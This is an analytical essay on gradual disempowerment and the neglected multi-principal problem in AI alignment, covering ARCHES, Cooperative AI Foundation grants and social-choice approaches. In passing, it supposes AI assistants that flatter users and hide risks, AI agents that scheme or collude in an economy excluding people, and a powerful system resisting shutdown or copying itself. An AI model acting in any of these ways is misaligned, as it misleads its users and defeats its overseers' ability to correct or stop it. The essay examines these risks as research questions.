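The answer also depends on who the principals are, because a well-organised institution can count as a single principal. A government's AI systems could serve its institutional interests perfectly while the public, and eventually most of its own officials, lost their say in what those interests were. Adding a second institution with the same problem would do little to help the public.

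Gradual disempowerment is therefore partly a problem of many principals. While people can still stop the process, they face the problem of agreeing on what to do. Once institutions no longer need them, ordinary people may not achieve much by agreeing.

### Would people with good advisers let this happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, makes the most detailed case against it. The author thinks the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in control, rather than nobody. If AI is aligned, the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could ask truthful, superhumanly capable assistants where events were heading. Once warned, they would have strong reasons to prevent their own loss of power. There might be only a few dozen of them, and they would deal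 with each other repeatedly, which would make bargains easier to keep.

One reply is that good advice doesn't settle who should make concessions. Critch and Krueger point out that countries tend to keep emitting carbon because of local economic incentives, despite the danger of their combined emissions. A deal to slow automation would have to settle how much each party gave up, and each would prefer that the others gave up more. Some leaders might also knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for the rest of their lives, whatever happened afterwards.

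*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests another reply in an attempt to make the scenario as plausible as possible. People might come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and companies would then sell such assistants. Some people would still want the truth, but others would dismiss their warnings as an attack. An assistant that avoids unwelcome subjects because its user wants it to is arguably doing what its principal asked.

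An adviser can also weaken the person it advises. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this formally. It defines the loss as what the person could have expected to achieve alone at the start, minus what they can expect to achieve as they continue to interact with the adviser, with both judged by their original goals. If someone could have expected 10 units of value alone but can now expect only 7, the loss is 3. Under the model's assumptions, what the person could secure by ignoring the adviser can shrink as the relationship develops, even though their goals stay the same.

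The model shows why we shouldn't assume that someone who starts to distrust an adviser can simply go back to how things were. It covers only one person and one adviser, so it doesn't show that world leaders would ignore a warning.

The objection about advisers seems strong against the claim that everyone, including the people at the top, will lose power, but it is much weaker against the claim that most people will. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* largely accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose labour they no longer needed.

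### Would owning the machines be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes the economic part of the argument. If AI systems don't earn wages, the income they generate goes to their owners, who will be people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to humans. The author guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

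Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this. They cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital does not protect people's power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. If nobody will pay for human work, people who live on investments and lose them cannot earn the money back, as a worker who loses her savings can.

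Formal authority can also outlast real authority. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he doesn't decide how the government spends them. This example only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because people who hold real power often notice when they are losing it and resist. Charles I, for example, fought a civil war and was executed.

If a small group of owners stayed in charge, most people would still have lost their influence, so the multi-principal problem would remain. Later attempts to define disempowerment don't settle how to treat this case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human influence as a number from 0 to 1 but doesn't specify how that influence is distributed among people. A score of 0.5 might describe a world in which everyone has moderate influence, or one in which a few people have a great deal.

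### Is handing over control bad, and can we wait?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that handing decisions to AI could be a good thing, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might make better decisions on their behalf. This is partly a disagreement about values. Kulveit and colleagues think that losing the ability to direct resources towards ends people have chosen would be an enormous loss, even if nobody's standard of living fell.

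Asking whether people could take back control is one way to narrow the disagreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and cannot realistically regain it, and acknowledges that dependence on AI need not lead to this. But Critch and Krueger give a reason to check early. Turning off a malfunctioning system may be politically impossible once society relies on it for something like food distribution.

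*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues for leaving most of the work until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and to get help from better AI. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it assumes that people will notice in time and still be able to act, even though the scenario weakens means of action such as votes, strikes and protests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they had already given up their authority. It also calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within military AI.

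*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. Their scenario requires AI to become a better substitute for people in almost every role, though it doesn't require a sudden leap in capabilities. A long pause in development, or a large set of jobs that AI never learned to do well, would leave people with more bargaining power than they have in that scenario.

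There is little direct evidence about whether the process has begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models and suggests how it might connect to the larger scenario. Before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams work faster but express human values less faithfully, they could still win business, and important work could drift away from what people care about even while people do part of it. The study does not treat deferring to an AI system as harmful in itself. The connection to society as a whole is a hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing the work of such teams with the work of people on their own.

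### Which ARCHES research would help

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the most relevant direction in ARCHES is probably human-compatible equilibria, the search for roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a person with software. But few such roles may exist once software is both better and cheaper. Shareable execution control could make a veto like the workers' technically possible, if the law required it early enough.

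Soldiers and officials can refuse an outrageous order, and social contract learning might preserve that possibility when AI replaces them. But Kulveit and colleagues expect some governments to want AI because it doesn't challenge authority. Methods for resolving disagreements about facts and plans could help people recognise the problem and share the burden of slowing down, but they would not make anyone more economically necessary.

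Other directions would help less. Private discussions for operating committees, better models of how committees deliberate, and protection against tampering mostly help the people who already control a system. Capacity oversight is meant to find groups that could build a prepotent system, but thousands of ordinary firms could replace their staff with software far less capable than that.

Some research on cooperation could even make disempowerment worse. Critch and Krueger warn that AI systems that learn to cooperate well might form a runaway economy that excludes people, and urge researchers to consider how humans would fit in. If the agents in the town of ten firms got better at making deals with one another, the owners would have one less reason to employ a human negotiator.

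## Did merging the two problems hide the multi-principal one?

Even if AI agents get better at making deals with one another, the people they serve may still disagree about what the deals should achieve. Researchers who treated both difficulties as a single "multi-agent" problem could easily mistake progress on cooperation between agents for progress on the whole problem, and might overlook the question of what AI should do when people disagree.

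Nobody seems to have claimed in print that merging the two problems hid the multi-principal one, so this is a hypothesis rather than a known controversy. The evidence for it is fairly weak. Many of the researchers involved knew the difference between the two problems, and much of the work on disagreeing principals continued under other names. Research on how several people can share control of one AI system did nearly vanish, but confusion about terms doesn't seem to be the main reason.

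### What would count as hiding

A paper can hide a problem, even unintentionally, by claiming to cover it and then discussing almost nothing but another problem. Openly limiting the paper's scope doesn't hide what falls outside it. Hammond and colleagues stated that they excluded risks that would be much the same with one AI system, so the exclusion alone doesn't support the hypothesis.

Other evidence could support the claim that merging the two problems hid the multi-principal one. For example, researchers might use "multi-agent" and "multi-principal" interchangeably, so that readers can't tell which problem a work addresses. They might assume that once agents cooperate, the people have nothing left to settle between them. Or funders might collect money for both problems and spend it on only one.

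The closest published complaint is Critch's. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), he argued that people in the rationalist and effective altruism communities had a blind spot about multi/multi delegation. But he was complaining that they neglected the whole subject, not that they confused its two parts. He hoped that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* was starting to correct the neglect.

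Christiano replied that Critch was the one lumping together two different things, bargaining among AI systems that represent different people and choosing actions for their effect on who holds power. He thought these communities did a lot of the first and little of the second. By his rough estimate, 10–20% of their work dealt with scenarios involving several AI systems, compared with under 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference.

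Christiano's 10–20% estimate included both game theory among AI systems and ways to align a system with several principals, so we can't infer from it how much of the work concerned disagreements between people. Critch accepted Christiano's distinction but said his main point did not depend on it.

### One word with several meanings

Recent works use the terms inconsistently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses "multi-principal alignment problem" for cases where an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it and the end user have conflicting claims on it. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents, calls a session multi-principal only if at least two independent principals each have an agent and nobody has authority over all the agents.

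The Cooperative AI Foundation's usage has also varied. In its *Research Grants 2025*, a "multi-agent" problem could involve several AI agents, or several humans and at least one AI agent. Its 2026 call for proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, uses "multi-principal, multi-agent" to describe agents that different actors deploy.

| Term | A committee with one assistant | Two households with an agent each | One firm with a team of agents |
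|---|---|---|---|
| "Multi-principal alignment problem" in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | yes | no | no |
| "Multi-principal" in *MPAC* | no | yes | no |
| "Multi-principal, multi-agent" in the 2026 call | no | yes | no |
| "Multi-agent" in the 2025 call | yes | yes | yes |

Someone who searched for research on multi-principal AI would therefore find a lot about separate agents and might conclude that the committee's problem was being dealt with. Even the word "principal" in a title doesn't reliably show that a paper is about several principals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses ideas from economics to explain why AI agents scheme. In the problem it describes, an agent has its own goals and knows things its principal doesn't, which can happen with only one principal.

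Still, each definition is clear enough within its own work. *MPAC* also acknowledges that when Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, no single person or system has the authority to decide. Alice and Bob have to agree, follow an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or go to an arbiter. A protocol can carry out such a policy, but somebody has to choose it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* similarly concludes that deciding whose interests take precedence is not a purely technical matter. The inconsistent vocabulary makes the multi-principal problem harder to find, but it doesn't show that researchers have mistaken it for something else.

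### Does cooperation count as an answer?

Hammond and colleagues start from the assumption that we usually want AI agents to work together to achieve their own goals or those of their deployers, which takes the goals as given. Suppose Ana wants to shut down the agent she shares with Ben, and Ben wants to keep it running. Their dispute involves only one AI agent, so it isn't miscoordination, conflict or collusion between AI agents. A researcher who used these three failure modes as a checklist would not find joint control of a system on it.

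This is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis, but leaving something off a list is different from claiming that the list is complete. Hammond and colleagues discuss respecting many people's values elsewhere, in their chapter on ethics. Hammond also co-wrote the work on delegation games, which shows that even fully cooperative agents need some way to weigh one principal against another, so Hammond is unlikely to have thought that cooperation settled everything.

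Sourbut and colleagues also describe a field that is divided, not merged, in which most research considers cooperation and alignment in isolation, for example by studying agents with the same objective, or one agent with one principal. If they are right, two groups of researchers could both neglect the multi-principal problem because each thinks it belongs to the other, even if no one confuses the terms.

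Some legal writing avoids the confusion. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that "single-single" alignment, of one agent with one person, might be inadequate as more people and groups use AI agents. It notes that the common law already recognises agents with several "co-principals". A trustee, for example, can have a duty to treat several beneficiaries impartially. Ana and Ben's shared agent might owe them a similar duty, although they could still disagree about what impartiality requires.

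### Where the grant money went

The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded research in this area since 2021, so it is a good test of whether money intended for both problems went to only one. It began with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic organisation Macroscopic Ventures. Its mission is to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, and in an early call for proposals it kept the scope "as wide as possible" within that mission.

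The foundation described 12 grants in a list last updated in December 2024 and five more in July 2025. One of these 17 grants clearly concerns disagreement among principals, meaning that its description includes working out what should happen when the people or institutions an AI system serves want different things.

That grant gave Ariel Procaccia of Harvard University $233,264 for a project called "Policy Aggregation". The system would learn each stakeholder's preferences by observing behaviour, then combine them into one policy. One approach treats each stakeholder's ranking of possible actions as a vote. The other multiplies the stakeholders' utilities together, much as the Nash bargaining solution multiplies gains. Both avoid some of the difficulty of comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

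A second grant is debatable. Finale Doshi-Velez, also at Harvard, received $213,707 to develop AI that supports negotiators in humanitarian crises. The parties to these negotiations disagree, but the system helps human negotiators and doesn't act for all the parties at once. Most of the other 15 grants fund research on how agents learn, bargain, coerce one another or develop norms.

Eleven of the 17 grants were in dollars and totaled about $3.09 million. Policy Aggregation received 7.6% of this, and the two Harvard projects together received 14.5%. The count leaves out four grants from 2025 that the foundation had not yet described, as well as anything it added to its list in its April 2026 update.

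The money was at least partly meant for both problems. Research on several people using one AI system could qualify under the 2025 call, which gave AI tools for collective decision-making in very large populations as an example of work the foundation might support. But the foundation never promised an even split, and the lists include only the winners. If few researchers in social choice applied, the imbalance would be due more to who applied than to how the foundation chose.

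One restriction in the 2025 call may matter more than the totals. The foundation told applicants that cooperative AI doesn't necessarily include helping humans cooperate to build AI, and that it funds "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI". This would allow a system that helped a town agree on how to use its reservoir, but it might exclude a way for rival laboratories to share control of a powerful system, which is one of the main things Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to work on.

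The 2025 call was also narrower than earlier ones. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, applicants had to choose from a set of research areas because the foundation had found it difficult to communicate its scope. The foundation prioritized research on agents' capabilities and propensities that affect cooperation. Another area was AI that helps people cooperate, which included both early exploration and working tools.

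In June 2026 the foundation and its partners, which included Google DeepMind and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, offered up to $10 million, roughly three times the total of the dollar grants above. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists four priorities:

- realistic environments for testing interacting agents
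- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail
- protocols for agents' identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor populations of agents and reduce the harm they cause together

None of these is about what principals should do when they disagree, even though the foundation writes of "multi-principal" interactions and names Critch and Krueger among the researchers it builds on. This seems to fit the hypothesis. But the foundation states plainly in the call that it is about risks from interacting agents, so applicants would know what it leaves out. The foundation planned to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

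The Cooperative AI Foundation's other activities have moved somewhat closer to disagreements between people. Audrey Tang, who championed online public consultation as a minister in Taiwan, joined its board in May 2025, and the foundation published takeaways from a workshop on AI for democracy in August 2026. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists one of Procaccia's students among the new fellows. Another fellow, Alistair Letcher, thinks that aligning AI with humanity is less pressing than "alignment between owners of AI and the rest of us".

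### The same problem under other names

Researchers outside the multi-agent risk literature addressed the multi-principal problem openly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. Anthropic still decided whether its products would follow the rules the public had helped write.

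In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers need social choice theory when people disagree about how a model should behave. They ask which people should give feedback, what form it should take, and how to combine it. The models of Ana and Ben's reservoir did not specify whom to ask for feedback.

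Stuart Russell, who had worked with Critch on the cake problem, was one of Conitzer's co-authors. Conitzer had received the first grant on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list, $500,000 to study how machines can avoid failures of cooperation, and he advised on Hammond and colleagues' report. He worked on both problems and evidently didn't think that solving one would solve the other.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregating preferences at all. They argue that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on.

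Suppose a shared assistant has to schedule a weekly meeting. A manager gains 10 points if it takes place at 7 a.m., while two employees with small children each lose 4. The total is 2, so an assistant that maximised the total would choose 7 a.m. An assistant that followed a standard against regular meetings outside working hours would reject that time, however much the manager wanted it.

This seems closer to how people expect a good secretary to behave. But the coworkers might also disagree about the standard, and then they have a multi-principal problem about rules instead of meeting times. That may be an improvement, since people sometimes agree more easily on a general rule before they know whom it will favour.

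Other researchers have tried to help people reach agreement themselves. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. It writes statements that a divided group might endorse. The P2P Foundation's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* reports that the study had 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

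*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* uses the Habermas Machine to discuss the difficulty of achieving broad participation, meaningful discussion and political equality together, which it calls a trilemma. A few dozen citizens can discuss a question carefully over several weekends, but this leaves out nearly everyone else. A referendum includes far more people but doesn't require them to discuss anything. AI might make it easier to include more people in a discussion, though it would need to mediate fairly.

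The Collective Intelligence Project has also run a recurring consultation about AI, called Global Dialogues, with more than 6,000 people in over 70 countries. According to the P2P Foundation, 58% of those sampled rated chatbots more trustworthy than elected representatives. This is a reason to take AI mediation seriously and to worry about who controls the mediator.

### Sending an agent to the meeting

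The newest work gives each person an agent that represents her in a collective decision. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, consider people who own shares through mutual funds. A few asset managers vote on these people's behalf but know little about what the investors want. This is a multi-principal problem whether or not the managers use AI.

*Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public platform the two built during a Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. Each person's agent interviews her, records her views, and then joins discussions where it is confident it can represent her. The agents propose statements for the group to endorse, each agent ranks them, and the platform selects the one that ranks highest overall.

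This deals with several questions that Hammond and colleagues left open when they suggested that agents could take part in collective decisions. An agent learns its principal's views by asking her. If it misstates them, or she changes her mind, she can edit what it said and the platform recalculates the result.

Low and Duys acknowledge that the interview can shape the views it is supposed to record. A parent may lean towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. They also acknowledge that the ranking method tends to favour bland statements that nobody minds, and that someone could send several agents or tell her agent to exaggerate. Exaggerating would be much like Ben misleading the robot about the water level.

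The hardest part was getting people to come back and check what their agents had said. Low and Duys tried emailing each person the position she was most likely to disagree with. They had treated revision as an afterthought but came to think it mattered most, because an agent that nobody corrects may end up representing the company that built its underlying model.

They also accept that predicting what someone would want is very different from having her permission to act for her. A system like Habermolt can help a group produce a statement, but the group needs other rules to decide whether that statement binds anyone.

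### What happened to the directions in ARCHES

This later work covers the multi/single directions in ARCHES unevenly. The comparison below is this reference's own and is based on each work's subject, not on whether it was written in response to ARCHES.

| Direction in ARCHES | Closest later work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 21. Privacy for operating committees | Tests of whether a shared assistant keeps one user's secrets from another | Keeping a committee's discussions from the system it oversees |
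| 22. Modelling committee deliberation | Agents that learn people's views and deliberate for them | Models of how an oversight committee will decide |
| 23. Moderating belief disagreements | AI facilitators that help groups share facts | Help for rival developers who disagree about safety |
| 24. Resolving planning disagreements | Social choice for AI, policy aggregation and AI mediation | An accepted way to decide who counts and how much |
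| 25. Shareable execution control | No clear successor | Ways for several parties to start, limit or stop one system |

Research on what a group wants has done well, but research on how a group can oversee and stop a powerful system has not. Confusing the multi-principal problem with AI-to-AI interaction could explain this difference only if it held back the second kind of research and not the first, and we would expect it to hold back both.

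### Was shared control too difficult?

Researchers tend to choose problems on which they can make progress. Critch suggested in 2021 that many people don't even believe a problem is real until they can imagine a solution. This would explain the success of social choice, which offers voting rules to compare and theorems to prove, and the popularity of games like the shared fishery, where researchers can easily measure the outcome by counting the fish.

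The difficulty of shared control is less obvious because a simple analysis requires only basic probability. Suppose three institutions oversee an AI system and their judgements are independent. Each recognises a real danger 80% of the time and mistakes a safe system for a dangerous one 5% of the time.

| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a safe one |
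|---|---|---|
| Any one institution | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three institutions to agree to a shutdown would leave a dangerous system running almost half the time, while letting any one of them shut it down would stop a safe system about one time in seven. Requiring two of the three looks like a reasonable compromise, and cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to divide a secret key so that any two of three holders can use it.

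Real institutions would be harder to model. They might all rely on the same misleading report, or one might threaten a shutdown to get something it wanted. The system might also resist, or copy itself elsewhere. These complications are serious, but researchers could study at least some of them with the game theory they apply to agents. So although tractability is a good explanation for what researchers chose to do, it only partly explains what they left out.

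### Brief chapters, separate fields and deliberate silence

The brevity of Critch and Krueger's discussion probably isn't the main reason these problems attracted little interest. Their chapters on multi/single and multi/multi delegation take up about eight pages each, compared with about 25 for single/single. But the single/single chapter has 12 research directions and the multi/multi chapter has four, so each direction gets roughly two pages in both. If brevity were the main reason, resolving planning disagreements should have been neglected too. Shareable execution control got only about a page, though, so brevity may have contributed a little.

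Several researchers have ties to both social choice and AI safety, which counts against another possible explanation, that these are separate academic fields and each left the overlap to the other. Conitzer has worked on both, Procaccia took a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Nisarg Shah, who is known for his work on social choice and fair division, co-wrote Hammond and colleagues' report. The fields are close enough for their members to know about each other's work. It is more plausible that researchers who work in both write separate papers for separate audiences.

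Part of Critch's account is that, for a time, influential rationalists deliberately avoided discussing whose values AI would serve, because they feared that companies and governments would start to fight over it. He sometimes did the same. As a graduate student, he had also become resistant to the question because he found that people raised it to change the subject from extinction.

This would explain why some early safety research focused on one system and one principal, but it doesn't explain the 2025 literature well. Critch argued in 2021 that the silence no longer served a purpose because states and companies were already competing. Hammond and colleagues discuss war, extortion and inequality at length, so they presumably weren't avoiding controversy.

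### Waiting for the product

The timing best fits a simpler explanation: researchers respond to the systems people are using. Chatbots began serving millions of people with different values in late 2022. Public consultations about how chatbots should behave and papers on pluralistic alignment followed in 2023 and 2024. Companies then began deploying agents that could act for their users, and most of the research on how such agents interact dates from 2025 and 2026. Yang and colleagues' tests of one assistant with several coworkers also came after companies had started selling AI for teams.

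The Cooperative AI Foundation gives a similar reason for its 2026 call. It says that most agents still work in teams under a single actor, but that agents from different actors are beginning to share digital infrastructure. Hammond and colleagues likewise say that multi-agent risks had been neglected partly because multi-agent systems were rare, and partly because even a single agent presents many unsolved problems.

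Critch expected something like this in 2020, when he scored how neglected he thought various fields were and would be in 2030, with 10 meaning extreme neglect. He predicted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would fall from 4 to 0, but computational social choice only from 5 to 4. He expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to have commercial uses, which give companies a reason to pay for it. His forecast didn't depend on anyone confusing the two problems.

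Confused terminology may have made the imbalance harder to notice, especially for someone who reads that a $10 million fund covers "multi-principal" interactions. But demand for working products explains more of the imbalance, including the neglect of shared control. No company needs a switch that its rivals can also use, and customers aren't asking for one. If researchers wait until somebody deploys a system that several institutions must control together, they will do the work later than Critch and Krueger thought it would be needed.
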